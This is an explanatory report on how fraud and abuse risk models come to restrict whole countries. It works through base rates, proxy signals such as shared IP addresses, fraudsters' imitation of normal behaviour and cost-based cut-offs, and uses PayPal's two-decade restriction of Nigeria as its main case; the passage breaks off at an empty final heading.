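# How fraud and abuse models come to penalise whole countries

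## What a risk model decides, and how Nigeria came to be restricted

A fraud risk model is a computer program that estimates how likely it is that a payment, an account or an application is fraudulent or abusive. Banks, online shops, payment companies and public benefit offices use these estimates to decide whom to serve. Most refusals affect one person or one payment, but some companies refuse or limit service to nearly everybody in a country or region, a practice called regional blocking. Nigeria is a long and fairly well documented case. PayPal, an American online payment company, cut the country off in 2004. It let Nigerians send money from 2014, but did not let individuals receive it until January 2026.

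### From score to decision

Whoever builds a risk model first picks a yes-or-no question whose answer will be known later. For card payments, the question is usually whether the payment will be charged back. A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it, usually at the merchant's expense. The builder then labels a large number of past payments as fraud if they were charged back and not fraud if they weren't. Fitting the model means finding which combinations of signals (the amount, the hour, the age of the account, the device, the internet address) went with which label. When a new payment arrives, the model uses the payment's signals to calculate a risk score, an estimate of the probability that the payment is fraudulent. If the model is accurate, about three in a hundred payments with a score of 0.03 turn out to be fraud.

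Labels can be wrong. A legitimate payment is labelled as fraud if the customer disputes a purchase they really made, and fraud goes unlabelled when the victim never checks their statement. Outside payments, the label often records a moderator's opinion. Afroz, Tschantz and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions*, cite an example from Jenna Burrell's research among internet users in Ghana. Asking a potential partner for money or gifts is socially acceptable there, but dating sites block Ghanaians for doing it. A model trained on those blocks would treat a local custom as a sign of fraud.

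A firm blocks a case when the case's risk score is above a cut-off that the firm chooses. It may wrongly refuse a legitimate person or payment, which is a wrongful block (a false positive), or wrongly let a fraudulent one through (a false negative). Because no fraud model separates legitimate cases from fraudulent ones perfectly, a lower cut-off stops more fraud but causes more wrongful blocks, and a higher one does the reverse.

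Scores also depend on the base rate, the share of cases in a group that are fraudulent. People often confuse it with the total amount of fraud. Adedeji Olowe, who founded the Nigerian lending-technology company Lendsqr, illustrates the difference in Techpoint Africa's *PayPal returns to Nigeria* by comparing a country that has $10 million in transactions and $3 million in fraud with one that has $10 billion in transactions and $100 million in fraud. The larger market loses far more money, but its base rate by value is 1%, against 30% in the smaller one. Cybercrime rankings mostly count totals, while a payment company needs to know the amount of fraud per payment from each country. In the 2007 figures that Techpoint Africa cites, the United States accounted for over 63% of perpetrators and Britain for 9.9%, with Nigeria third, but nobody proposed restricting the United States.

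The fraud-screening firm CyberSource surveyed 200 British shopping sites in 2013 and found that 1.26% of online orders were fraudulent, according to BusinessTech's *PayPal pushes further into Africa* (2014). CyberSource also estimated that merchants refused 2.7% of orders on suspicion of fraud in the United States and Canada, 5.5% in Europe and 8.2% in Latin America. The rate in Latin America was about three times that in the United States and Canada, but the figures don't include how many of the refused orders were good.

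In an invented country A, 2% of payments are fraudulent, and in another, B, 0.2% are. Every payment is for $100. The firm keeps a $1 fee on each payment but has to return the $100 if the payment is fraudulent, so it earns $1 on a good payment and loses $99 on a fraudulent one. Out of 10,000 payments from A, 200 are fraudulent and 9,800 are good; out of 10,000 from B, 20 are fraudulent and 9,980 are good. The risk in A is ten times as high, but 98% of payments from A are still good. A firm that refused every payment from A would block 49 good payments for each fraud it stopped.

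The base rate reaches the individual's score through Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of fraud given a signal = odds of fraud before the signal × (frequency of the signal among fraudulent payments ÷ its frequency among good ones)

Suppose that a mismatch between billing and delivery address is ten times as common among fraudulent payments as among good ones, in both countries. The odds of fraud before the signal are 1 to 49 in A and 1 to 499 in B. With the mismatch they become 10 to 49 and 10 to 499, which are probabilities of about 17% and 2%. The customer from A now has a risk score more than eight times that of a customer from B who did the same thing. The customer from B with the mismatch scores about as high as a customer from A about whom the firm knows only the country. If the base rates are right, the scores are right on average, so a model can work correctly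 and still give an honest customer in A a higher score than an honest customer in B who behaves the same way.

### Bans, written rules and learned patterns

Regional blocking takes three forms. Under a blanket ban, the company refuses every visitor or customer from a country. Under a written rule, staff set conditions in advance, which may include location, payment method, the goods ordered or the number of purchases attempted in one session. Under a learned pattern, the model works out from past labels which combinations of data went with fraud, and people from one country may get high scores as a by-product. Each form can take effect when someone loads a page, opens an account, checks out or is due a payout.

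An auditor can find the line that names the country in a ban or a written rule, but a learned pattern has no such line. Even a model that isn't given the country as an input can reconstruct it from proxy features, which are signals that carry information about country without naming it. Examples include a phone prefix, or the use of a VPN (a service that masks a user's location) by people trying to get around an earlier block.

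This division comes from two researchers who set out in 2017 to learn how people in fraud prevention reason about whole countries. They interviewed 11 experts without a fixed questionnaire. One of them also attended four gatherings: a dating-industry conference in Los Angeles with about 150 participants, the financial-technology fair Money20/20 Europe in Copenhagen with more than 4,000, an internet-governance forum in Washington, and a community meeting in San Jose about PayPal's absence from Palestine. An anti-fraud professional told them that a large online shop automatically cancelled orders from Ghana, Nigeria, the Philippines and Malaysia. An IT director said security vendors push country blocking on managers, who can then at least say they have done something. A specialist in emerging markets at a payments company wanted an objective risk score for every country, but admitted that the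 staff went by their feelings.

The researchers chose interviewees to get a broad range of views, so the interviews are good evidence of how practitioners think, but not of how often they block. The researchers also didn't test a working model. Their worry that learned patterns would continue the exclusions of the older bans is plausible, but it rests on interviews, and they had no error rates by country to check it against.

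In parallel work, Afroz and colleagues tried to count the websites that block visitors from Pakistan or Africa. They took 7,081 web addresses from lists of the most visited sites worldwide, by country and by category, and loaded each one from 16 connections in nine countries over three days in May 2018. For Pakistan and Africa separately, they kept only the sites that always loaded in the United States but failed in the same way every time from every connection in the region. They then checked these sites by hand. To rule out censorship by the visitor's own government, they traced how far each request travelled along the network before it got a response. A response from the website's own server meant that the website was blocking the visitor. They found 42 sites unavailable in Pakistan and confirmed that the server was blocking visitors at 14 of them. For Africa, they found 19 and confirmed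 13.

Those counts are only 0.6% and 0.3% of the list. (The two researchers who did the interviews later quoted them as 8.4% and 3.8%, which divides the counts by 500, the length of just one of the lists.) The counts are also underestimates, since the method discards every doubtful case. More important for Nigeria, the African connections were in Botswana, Kenya and South Africa, with none in West Africa, where complaints are most frequent. The crawl could also detect only pages that fail to load, so a site that opens in Lagos but then refuses a Lagos customer's card would count as available.

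Few of the block pages gave a reason, so it is mostly unknown why the servers refused visitors. On web forums, Afroz and colleagues found merchants openly discussing blocking countries. One had paid for a service that blocks a list of countries and wrote, "Haven't had a single Nigerian order since." The merchant could not tell how many of the missing orders would have been honest. Sites could also have a financial reason to block visitors, unrelated to fraud. One content-delivery network, a company that hosts copies of websites close to their visitors, charged more than twice as much for traffic in South Africa as in North America, which mattered to sites that expected few South African sales.

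### PayPal in Nigeria, 2004 to 2026

PayPal shut out people in Nigeria, Ghana and several other countries in 2004, citing fraud, according to TechCabal's *PayPal returns to Nigeria after two decades. This time through Paga* (2026). Evidence from the time suggests that Nigerians were excluded completely, although WeeTracker's *Kenyans Furious At PayPal As Frozen Funds And Banned Accounts Hit Many*, like many recent articles, says that Nigerian accounts became "send only" that year. In Global Voices' *Africa* (2007), the blogger Oluniyi Ajao complains that PayPal's African customers can only send money, and adds that Nigeria, Egypt and Ghana are excluded even from that. In 2011 the Nigerian writer Mfonobong Nsehe tried to pay for a domain name from Lagos with an account he had opened as a student in Switzerland, and PayPal froze the account. He supplied his passport and utility bills, but PayPal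 replied that it did "not accept Nigerian residents into its network", according to WeeTracker's *PayPal’s Push For African Markets It Once Shunned Reopens Old Wounds* (2025).

The send-only period seems to have begun in June 2014, when PayPal announced its entry into ten new countries, including Nigeria. BusinessTech reported the terms that week, as explained by Rupert Keeley, PayPal's head of Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Nigerians with a suitable bank card could open an account and pay merchants abroad, but they could not send money to one another, and Nigerian merchants could not receive any. A partnership with First Bank also covered only outgoing payments. *PayPal ramps up operations in Africa*, published by Payments Industry Intelligence, reported that a PayPal representative later said the company might expand its services over time but was "satisfied" for now.

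This change helped shoppers in Lagos but did almost nothing for freelancers, who still couldn't receive money through PayPal, the standard way for foreign clients to pay. WeeTracker quotes Rukky Kofi, who passed the screening for an online job worth about $1,000 a month, then learned that the employer paid only through PayPal. For *Nigeria Finally Got PayPal Access Through Paga*, Usulor interviewed a designer who had relied on friends and strangers abroad to collect fees and wire the money on.

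Others used PayPal accounts anyway, and some lost their balances. Kenneth Nwakanma had $15,000 from freelance work in an account that PayPal restricted in 2020. After months of appeals, PayPal closed the account, held the money for 180 days and then took all but $45 to cover what it called harm against PayPal. WeeTracker tells the story from Nwakanma's side, and PayPal's grounds are not public. Such cases are hard to judge partly because running an account from Nigeria could itself break PayPal's terms. Usulor reports that people have defended the closures on this basis.

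A second partnership, in 2021, connected PayPal with Flutterwave, a large African payments company. It let businesses, but not individuals, take money from PayPal customers. Techpoint Africa writes that the partnership "eventually fizzled out".

PayPal returned to Nigeria on 27 January 2026 through Paga, a Nigerian mobile-wallet company with more than 21 million users. Customers link a PayPal account to a Paga wallet, receive payments from abroad and withdraw them in naira, according to the companies' joint announcement in Nairametrics' *PayPal goes live in Nigeria through Paga* (2026). TechCabal reports that payments can come from more than 200 countries. Customers have to identify themselves to both companies. Condia's *Paga set to take up unresolved PayPal issues for its users* (2026) reports Paga's founder, Tayo Oviosu, as saying that the checks would include the National Identification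 Number and the Bank Verification Number, which links a person's biometric data to their bank accounts, as well as transaction monitoring.

Complaints began within hours. WeeTracker's *PayPal Promised Nigerians A Fresh Start* (2026) collected several. One user tested the service with a one-dollar payment, and PayPal restricted the account at once. A data analyst named Precious completed the paperwork and received $380 from a client in mid-February, but PayPal held the money until 9 March. After another user, Abdulaziz, received $290, PayPal closed his account and rejected his appeal. Oviosu replied to him publicly that Paga had reviewed the case with PayPal and considered it a valid "risk-based decision", because of behaviour he could not disclose.

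Oviosu denied that the problem was widespread. He told WeeTracker that tens of thousands of people had linked accounts and moved money without trouble, and that the average user had already withdrawn twice. He attributed the restrictions to PayPal's compliance checks and "automated risk monitoring systems", and said a common trigger was people photographing a picture of their identity card instead of the card itself. That would be a reason specific to the person, at least in form. But neither company has published how many Nigerian accounts PayPal restricted, or the corresponding share in any other country, so neither the complaints nor Oviosu's figure shows how common restrictions are. The country rule on incoming payments has gone, and PayPal's global risk scoring, which Oviosu says still applies, now decides individual cases that the rule used to decide all at once. Whether those scores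 take location into account is not public.

The arrangement is still in place but incomplete. PayPal tells new customers in Nigeria to link a partner bank before they can receive money. Paga lists topping up a PayPal balance from a Paga wallet as "coming soon". Not every company accepts Nigerian PayPal accounts yet. A freelancer told Usulor that Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, would not pay out $96 to a PayPal account because the account was Nigerian. The lawyer Najib Adamu Usman has started a petition, *Investigate PayPal fund freezes for Nigerian users*, asking the federal consumer-protection commission to look into frozen balances from the earlier years. It had 336 signatures when Usulor wrote. Neither PayPal nor the commission answered Usulor's questions.

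### The reasons PayPal gave

PayPal has never issued a single detailed statement of why it restricted Nigeria, as TechEconomy's *Nigeria’s digital economy is ready, PayPal isn’t* points out. The fullest account of the 2004 decision is second-hand and comes from ModernGhana's *Flashback*. In this account, PayPal said its fraud monitoring had detected stolen North American and European cards being used from internet connections in the countries concerned. Weak national identity systems and loose banking rules made it easy to set up accounts with stolen details, and local police could not follow complex schemes. *Flashback* also reports that PayPal described the block as temporary and gave no figures. Techpoint Africa repeats the main points and adds compliance risk as a reason. Neither outlet reproduces a document from PayPal, so these reasons are best treated as plausible but unconfirmed.

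They fit what outsiders know of the period. Nigeria had no central digital identity system when PayPal left, and Techpoint Africa cites an estimate by VeriSign, an internet-security company, that Nigeria accounted for 4.81% of internet fraud transactions worldwide when fewer than a tenth of Nigerians were online. A high base rate of fraud among the few Nigerian payments of 2004 is therefore quite believable. The same reasoning is harder to justify for the two decades that followed. Nigeria introduced the Bank Verification Number and the National Identification Number during that time, and its interbank settlement system recorded a fall in fraud cases from about 124,000 in 2021 to under 96,000 in 2023, while the volume of digital payments surged. However, those figures cover domestic payments, so they would not include fraud committed with stolen American cards.

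No public evidence shows that a model made the 2004 decision. The "fraud monitoring systems" mentioned in later accounts may explain how PayPal noticed the stolen cards, but neither outlet claims that PayPal used scores to draw up the list of countries. In 2011 PayPal told Nsehe that it did not accept Nigerian residents, which describes a policy that applies to everyone regardless of their score. The Nigerian case therefore began as a blanket ban, and as far as outsiders can tell, automated scoring of individuals came only at the end.

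### Collective penalties and sanctions

In this report, a collective penalty is a burden placed on people for what others from the same place did, with no practical way for them to clear themselves. PayPal's treatment of Nsehe meets this definition. He sent his documents, but they made no difference because PayPal objected to where he lived. The restrictions of 2026 are harder to classify. A customer who has to photograph an identity card again is inconvenienced but can get the restriction lifted. Abdulaziz could not get his lifted, but if Oviosu is right, PayPal acted on something Abdulaziz himself did.

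Such a penalty can arise without anyone wanting to punish people. Afroz and colleagues found some malice on the forums they read, where one poster sent all Nigerian visitors to an FBI fraud-complaint page "just for fun", but most of the merchants wanted to stop losing money and thought they had few sales to lose. An honest customer usually receives no explanation and cannot tell which motive was behind the penalty. Afroz and colleagues draw an analogy with disparate impact in American employment law, where a large difference in outcomes between groups must be justified even if the employer meant no harm. They leave open whether fraud is sufficient justification.

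When sanctions law bars a company from serving residents of a country, the company has no probability to estimate and no cut-off to choose, and better evidence about an individual customer would usually not free it to act differently. Such blocks are common enough to distort any count of country blocks. *403 Forbidden* (McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) measured geographic blocking on a wider scale and lists legal requirements first among websites' reasons for it. Afroz and colleagues cite a measurement from Cuba in which 111 of 4,434 popular domains were unavailable; 51 of the 111 were also unavailable in Sudan, and both countries were under American sanctions.

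The reported reasons for PayPal's absence from Nigeria are fraud, weak identification and compliance. Compliance comes closest to being a legal reason. Anti-money-laundering rules require a payment company to know its customers and watch for suspicious transfers, but they generally let the company decide how. A company that finds the checks too expensive in some country can comply by having no customers there. PayPal could lawfully have made a different choice about Nigeria, as it did in 2026.

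## Choosing signals: why adapting fraudsters push a model towards location

Proxy features can make a risk model's scores closely follow a customer's country even when the builder leaves country out. Fraudsters make this worse by working out which signals get them refused and changing the ones that are easy to change. The model then comes to depend on the remaining signals, which often include the customer's origin.

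### Signals that carry location

| Signal | How it carries country | Honest people it can count against |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Registries assign blocks of addresses to providers in particular countries | Anyone who shares an address with an abuser |
| Card-issuing country | The first digits of a card number identify the bank | Customers of every bank in a country with a high base rate |
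| Mismatch between card and internet address | It compares two countries | Migrants, travellers, students abroad |
| Phone prefix | The number begins with a country code | Everyone with a local number |
| Identity document | A particular state issued it | Citizens of that state, wherever they live |
| Language | Spelling and phrasing vary by region | Speakers of a regional variety of English |
| VPN use | It hides the country, but is itself more common where companies have blocked visitors | People getting around an earlier block, or protecting their privacy |

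Some of these signals flag people whom a rule about residence would miss. If a Nigerian student living in Geneva pays with a Lagos bank card, the card and the internet address are from different countries. Mfonobong Nsehe had the reverse problem when he used his Swiss PayPal account from Lagos.

Suppose a builder deletes the country field but keeps the phone prefix. The invented countries A and B, where 2% and 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, have 10,000 customers each, and every customer makes one payment. In A, 95% of customers have a local number and 5% have a number from B. In B, 2% have a number from A. In total, 9,700 customers have a prefix from A. If fraud within each country is equally common whichever number people have, about 190 of their payments are fraudulent, which gives them a risk score of 1.96%. With the country field, customers from A scored 2%, so deleting it makes almost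 no difference to most of them. It helps only the 500 customers from A with a foreign number, whose score falls to about 0.3%.

A builder can test how much deleting the country achieved by training a second model to predict it from the remaining signals. If the predictions are usually right, the risk model can reconstruct the country too. Deleting all the proxy features as well loses much more useful information, since most of them also carry information about the individual. For example, a mismatch between card and internet address is more common when someone has stolen the card.

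Commercial systems also use more signals than anyone could sort through by hand. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* describes Radar, the American payment company's fraud tool, whose model uses hundreds of risk factors for each payment, along with data from other businesses on Stripe's network. Radar scores payments from 0 to 99 and by default blocks those that score 75 or more. The document does not list the factors, so a merchant reading it cannot tell how much of a score comes from location.

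### Many people behind one address

An internet address can also mislead a model in a second way, because many people may share it. IPv4, the older and still common address system, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, and organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks decades ago. Internet providers elsewhere therefore often use equipment called carrier-grade NAT to put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind a single address. Subscribers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

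In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed looked for addresses shared by many subscribers in the traffic of Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects websites. They first collected examples they could be fairly sure of. They traced the route to the internet from more than 9,000 measurement devices around the world and checked whether it passed through an address from a range reserved for carrier-grade equipment. They also searched the names that providers give their addresses for abbreviations such as "cgnat". For comparison, they gathered VPN and proxy addresses from public directories and their own subscriptions. This gave them more than 200,000 shared addresses, 180,000 VPN or proxy addresses and close to 900,000 that served a single subscriber.

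They then trained a classifier to tell the three kinds apart by their traffic. A shared address has a much wider variety of devices behind it than a household address, and those devices visit a wider variety of sites. The classifier's output matched the labels 98% of the time on addresses held back from training.

Giotsas and Fayed then compared how the shared addresses behaved with how websites treated them. On average, Cloudflare's bot detection attributed 7% of the requests from a shared address to automated programs, against 13.1% for other addresses. The medians were almost equal, at 4.8% and 4.7%. The averages differ because some unshared addresses had very high bot rates, up to 100%. Yet websites rate-limited shared addresses three times as often as the others, capping how many requests they would accept in a given time.

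Cloudflare's own bot scores worked well on shared addresses. The extra rate limiting came from rules set by Cloudflare's customers, probably because those rules count requests per address. A limit of 100 requests a minute is generous for one household, but 500 phones sharing an address can easily exceed it through normal use, and the site then cuts them all off.

The threefold difference is between shared and unshared addresses worldwide, and it is measured per address rather than per person, so it does not show how often sites slow down users in Africa. But Africa had far more distinct clients per shared address than any other region, so honest users there are more exposed to these limits and to the consequences of what a stranger on the same address does.

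The same thing can happen inside a risk model. Someone testing stolen cards will try many of them from one connection, so the number of cards recently used at an IP address is a sensible signal of fraud. A busy mobile network in Lagos would also produce a high number, because its customers share a small pool of addresses. The count then becomes a proxy for region, even though the builder chose it to detect card testing.

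### How imitation makes country decisive

In practice, fraudsters study the model's decisions and change their behaviour to pass. This puts the model under adversarial pressure, which the discussion so far has left out. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a case reported by Bloomberg from phone-based lending, where companies grant small loans based on how applicants use their phones. A fraudster spent several months working out one lender's approval patterns with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

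A numerical example shows how this affects honest customers. In countries A and B, 95% of honest customers behave in ways the firm regards as normal, such as browsing before buying and ordering at ordinary hours. At first, only 10% of fraudsters do. Of the 10,000 payments from A, 9,800 are good and 200 fraudulent, so 9,310 good payments and 20 fraudulent ones look normal. The risk of a normal-looking payment from A is therefore 20 out of 9,330, or 0.21%. In B it is 2 out of 9,483, or 0.02%. The firm blocks payments with a risk above 1%, roughly the point at which its $1 fee stops covering its expected losses, so it accepts normal-looking customers from both countries and blocks the unusual ones.

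Then the fraudsters learn to browse before buying, and 80% of them now look normal, though their number hasn't changed. When the firm retrains its model on the new outcomes, the scores change as follows.

| Customer | Risk before imitation | Decision | Risk after imitation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, normal-looking | 0.21% | Accept | 1.7% | Block |
| A, unusual | 27% | Block | 7.5% | Block |
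| B, normal-looking | 0.02% | Accept | 0.17% | Accept |
| B, unusual | 3.5% | Block | 0.8% | Accept |

The firm now blocks every customer from A and accepts every customer from B. Behaviour still affects the scores but no longer changes any decision. The fraud rate in A and the conduct of its honest customers have not changed.

The model shifts towards country because the relative strength of the two signals has changed. Before fraudsters imitated normal customers, an unusual-looking customer had 171 times the odds of fraud of a normal-looking one from the same country. Afterwards, the ratio is under 5. The odds in A are still about 10 times those in B, so country is now the stronger signal, even though it is no more accurate than before.

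The switch happens well before 80% of fraudsters imitate normal customers, because the risk among normal-looking customers in A rises above 1% once about 47% of fraudsters behave normally. In B, even if every fraudster behaved normally, the risk would be only 0.21%, the level at which the firm accepted people from A.

The firm blocked 198 of the 220 fraudulent payments from the two countries before the imitation and blocks 200 afterwards, so a team that watched only the fraud it stopped would hardly notice a change. But wrongful blocks rise from 989, split almost equally between A and B, to 9,800, all in A.

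The example is deliberately simple. It has one behavioural signal, fraudsters in both countries imitate normal customers equally well, and none of them fakes their location. Its result also depends on how the base rates compare with the cut-off. If 0.5% of payments from A were fraudulent, the fraud rate among its normal-looking customers would be just above 0.5% even with perfect imitation, and the firm would keep serving them.

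### How people respond to a model's weights

Björkegren and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence on the selection of signals, and their theory shows when faking does harm. They consider a rule that adds a fixed weight, β, to a person's score for each unit of some behaviour, such as a phone call. A person who would naturally make x₀ calls can make x calls instead, at a cost of ½c(x − x₀)², where c measures how hard the behaviour is to fake. Weighing the gain of βx against this cost, the person does best by choosing

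x = x₀ + β/c

People therefore shift their behaviour most where the weight is large and faking is easy. If everybody shifted by the same amount, the builder could subtract it and lose no accuracy. Accuracy suffers when some people can fake more easily than others, because a high value may then belong either to the right sort of person or to a skilled faker. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik call this muddling. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the same work, summarise Frankel and Kartik's result as showing that muddling reduces the information available in a market. Fraud is a severe case, since fraudsters have a strong incentive to fake and most honest customers never think of it.

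As a remedy, Björkegren and colleagues propose choosing weights that will predict well after people have responded to them. In the paper's online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate a situation close to fraud detection, in which the people the rule should favour are the ones who find faking hardest. The rule uses two behaviours, and the second is 5,000 times as hard to fake as the first. An ordinary model fitted to data without faking gives them weights of 1.96 and 1.02, while the model that accounts for faking gives them 0.31 and 1.82. Once people respond, the average squared error is 80 for the ordinary model and 29 for the other.

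A firm that doesn't know about this method will move in the same direction just by retraining. In another of the simulations, the first retraining cut the weight on the most easily faked behaviour from 3.01 to −0.02 and raised the weight on one twice as hard to fake from 0.10 to 2.84. People then began faking the second behaviour, the next retraining restored the original weights, and the model kept alternating between two bad rules. People can't fake a signal they cannot change at all, so its weight would not swing back for this reason.

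The experiment took place in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners. Each installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and movements. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, which showed how they behaved with no reason to fake. In others the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Björkegren and colleagues used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to fake. Sending texts was the easiest. Making calls was more than ten times as hard, and receiving calls, which requires somebody else's help, was more than twice as hard as making them. Irregular patterns, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day, were harder to fake than simple totals.

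In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people it classified as, for instance, high earners. Some participants were scored by an ordinary model and others by one designed to account for faking, and some in each group were shown the exact weights. For income, the weight on each text sent was −0.395 in the ordinary model and −0.107 in the model designed to account for faking. The second model kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to fake.

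Across all the traits tested, revealing the weights increased the ordinary model's prediction error by 23%. When the anticipating model's weights were revealed, its error was 9.3% higher than that of the ordinary model with secret weights. The difference between the two revealed models was statistically significant for all traits together, but not for income alone.

These figures probably overstate the benefit for a typical model. The researchers chose traits partly because the two methods gave different rules for them, which favours traits whose rules are easy to game. The participants were also earning small rewards rather than committing fraud. The experiment does show that ordinary people who can see a model's weights respond to them within a week, and that moving weight to signals that are harder to manipulate limits the damage. When participants could not see the weights, their behaviour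 did not consistently shift towards what the model rewarded. Keeping a model secret therefore makes it safer for a while, but fraudsters can adapt without seeing the weights, as the one with 30 SIM cards did.

Of all the behaviours measured, the share of time a person spent within half a kilometre of the study's office had the highest estimated cost to change. That ranking is believable, since few people will rearrange their week for a few shillings. The estimate itself is unreliable, as it went from 3.4 million in the preliminary analysis to 184 billion in the final one. The study also measured location only within a single city, using the phone itself.

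*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) traces the idea of using signals that are hard to manipulate to George Akerlof, who suggested in 1978 that taxes and welfare programmes could work better if they took account of such attributes, or "tags". Country of origin is a tag, but it is as hard for honest people to change as for dishonest ones. An honest customer who gets a high fraud score for ordering at three in the morning can order at noon next time, but a customer who gets one for being Nigerian cannot change that. The 2023 version also notes that several phone lenders restricted their lending after facing manipulation, though it does not describe which borrowers lost access.

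### Location in the labels

The choice of signals can also favour location because the people who labelled the cases relied on it. *Automatically Dismantling Online Dating Fraud* (Suarez-Tangil, Edwards and colleagues, 2019) uses data from a small dating site that screened its members heavily and published the profiles it had rejected as scams, along with the moderators' reasons. The data run to March 2017 and cover only that site's moderators, so they don't show how dating companies work now.

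Moderators could give several reasons for one profile. In 87% of cases they noted that the internet address contradicted the stated location, and in 62% that the address belonged to a proxy. In 28%, or 968 profiles, the address was in a country they considered suspicious, such as one in West Africa. They cited suspicious language in 72%, which included text recycled from earlier scams and what they called "Nigerian wording". A Nigerian who truthfully gave their location as Lagos would have passed the check for a contradictory location but could still have failed on country and language.

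The number of honest West Africans the site turned away is unknown. The published data include internet addresses only for rejected profiles, so no one can work out what share of members with a Ghanaian or Nigerian address the moderators rejected. The moderators may well have been right about most of the people they rejected from these countries. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues cite an earlier study in which most of the scammers who answered decoy personal adverts were in West Africa.

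The researchers trained a model on the moderators' decisions, using each profile's stated details, photographs and written description. Among the stated details, latitude was the most useful signal after occupation. This does not show that the model penalised West Africa, because the latitude was that of the place a member claimed to live in, and nearly three-quarters of the scam profiles that gave a location claimed the United States. Of two honest members whom the system misjudged under both of its main settings, one said they lived in Texas and the other near London.

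A few scammers did declare places such as Ghana. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues suggest they may have done so because the site compared stated locations with internet addresses. If so, the check also made a truthful answer of "Ghana" more suspicious, because scammers there now risked being caught if they lied about their country.

The model also did slightly worse on profiles that moderators had rejected partly for a suspicious country, finding 90% of them compared with about 93% of scam profiles overall. The researchers suggest that their model did not yet reflect expert knowledge of where scammers are. Some of these profiles may instead have belonged to honest people and contained no other signs of a scam. The gap is about seven profiles, too few to decide between the two explanations.

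### Faked locations and better signals

A person's actual whereabouts are hard to fake, as the argument so far has assumed, but a company usually sees only an internet address. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues point out that scammers can rent unregistered proxies cheaply or route their traffic through hacked home computers. On their evidence, location was one of the easier things to disguise. They considered a profile's text and pictures harder to disguise, because a scammer who makes a profile look less like a scam may also make it less attractive to victims.

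If enough fraudsters disguise their country, the signal can reverse. Suppose that 150 of the 200 fraudsters in A rent internet addresses in B. The fraud rate among customers who appear to be in A drops to 0.5%, while in B it rises to 1.7%. A firm that retrained its model on these outcomes would start to favour A. Fraudsters therefore push a model towards whatever signals they currently find hard to fake. For an organised group with a budget for proxies, those may not include the internet address.

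The relief for A may be small. A firm that notices the disguises can add proxy detection, which also catches honest VPN users, or use signs of origin that are harder to forge, such as the phone number or identity document. Written rules also stay in place until someone changes them. A merchant who blocked Nigerian addresses years ago still blocks Nigerians who don't hide their location, even though fraudsters can get through by hiding theirs.

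The more hopeful objection is that hard-to-fake signals need not have anything to do with origin. In the dating study's final test, a model using only stated details such as age, occupation and location caught 903 of 1,099 scam profiles and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,874 ordinary ones. With photographs and descriptions added, it caught 1,021 and wrongly flagged 40. The improvement remained after the researchers removed near-duplicate profiles. But the study treated the moderators' decisions as correct, so the comparison cannot reveal any mistakes they made about whole countries.

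A customer's record gives payment companies similar evidence. Suppose that in country A, after fraudsters have begun imitating honest customers, 70% of honest customers but only 5% of fraudsters use an account with a year of undisputed purchases, and that these shares are the same whether or not the customer looks normal in other ways. That group contains 6,860 honest customers and 10 fraudsters, a risk of about 0.15%. The firm can accept them all and still block 190 of the 200 fraudulent payments. Most honest customers in A can then buy again, with the same base rate and the same cut-off. Data pooled across many businesses, like Stripe's, is attractive partly because it lets a shop recognise a reliable customer who has never bought from it before.

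Knowing more about an address can also help. A site can allow more requests from an address if it knows that 500 people share it. Giotsas and Fayed write that Cloudflare is adapting its security products along these lines.

A builder also doesn't have to discard every signal that fraudsters can fake. Björkegren and colleagues used their Nairobi estimates to predict how well an ordinary model would do if it could use only the half of the behaviours that were hardest to fake. For income, the predicted error under full disclosure fell from $3.88 to $3.60. For intelligence, it rose very slightly. The model that kept the easily faked signals but gave them less weight did best in both cases, though by a narrow margin. A firm that responds to faked behaviour by dropping all behavioural signals and keeping only country is therefore likely to lose useful information about individuals.

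In the example, though, 2,940 honest customers in A don't have a good record, and the firm would still refuse them. Some are new, and others may have tried for years to open accounts with companies that did not accept people from A.

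## Setting the cut-off: who pays for each kind of error

The firm refuses customers in country A who lack a good record because their payments have a fraud risk of about 6%, well above its 1% cut-off. The firm bases that cut-off on what it gains from a legitimate payment and loses on a fraudulent one, without counting the harm a refusal does to the customer.

### The cut-off that costs the firm least

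Let p be a payment's risk score, m the firm's gain if the payment is good and L its loss if the payment is fraudulent. A firm that accepts the payment gains m with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so on average it makes

(1 − p)m − pL

A firm that refuses makes nothing. Accepting is therefore better as long as (1 − p)m is greater than pL, which rearranges to

p < m/(m + L)

The firm in the examples gains $1 on each good payment and loses $99 on each fraudulent one, so it needs at least 99 good payments to make up for each fraudulent one. Its cut-off is therefore a 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, chance of fraud.

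More fraud in a country raises its customers' risk scores, but it doesn't change the score at which a payment stops being worth accepting, because the base rate isn't in the formula for the cut-off. If the model already takes country into account, a firm that also sets a stricter cut-off for country A is counting that country's fraud rate twice.

The cut-off depends heavily on the profit margin. A shop that pays $70 for a coat and sells it for $100 gains $30 on a good sale and loses $70 on a fraudulent one, so it breaks even at a 30% risk of fraud, which is its cut-off. The shop would accept a customer with a 6% risk, but a payment company that earns 1% of the sale and has to cover the whole $100 if it is fraudulent would not. If both must approve the sale, the company with the thinner margin in effect sets the cut-off.

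Commercial systems also weigh the costs of errors when they have more than two choices. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* describes how the company decides whether to block a payment, show a puzzle that filters out bots or ask the customer's bank to confirm who is paying. For each option, Stripe estimates the probability that the customer completes the purchase, the probability of fraud and the cost, and picks the option with the highest expected profit. A wrongful block counts as lost revenue. Stripe says it blocks fewer than 0.05% of legitimate transactions, but that is an average over all its customers, and a small country could have a far higher rate without changing the average much.

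### Thin margins and cross-border fraud

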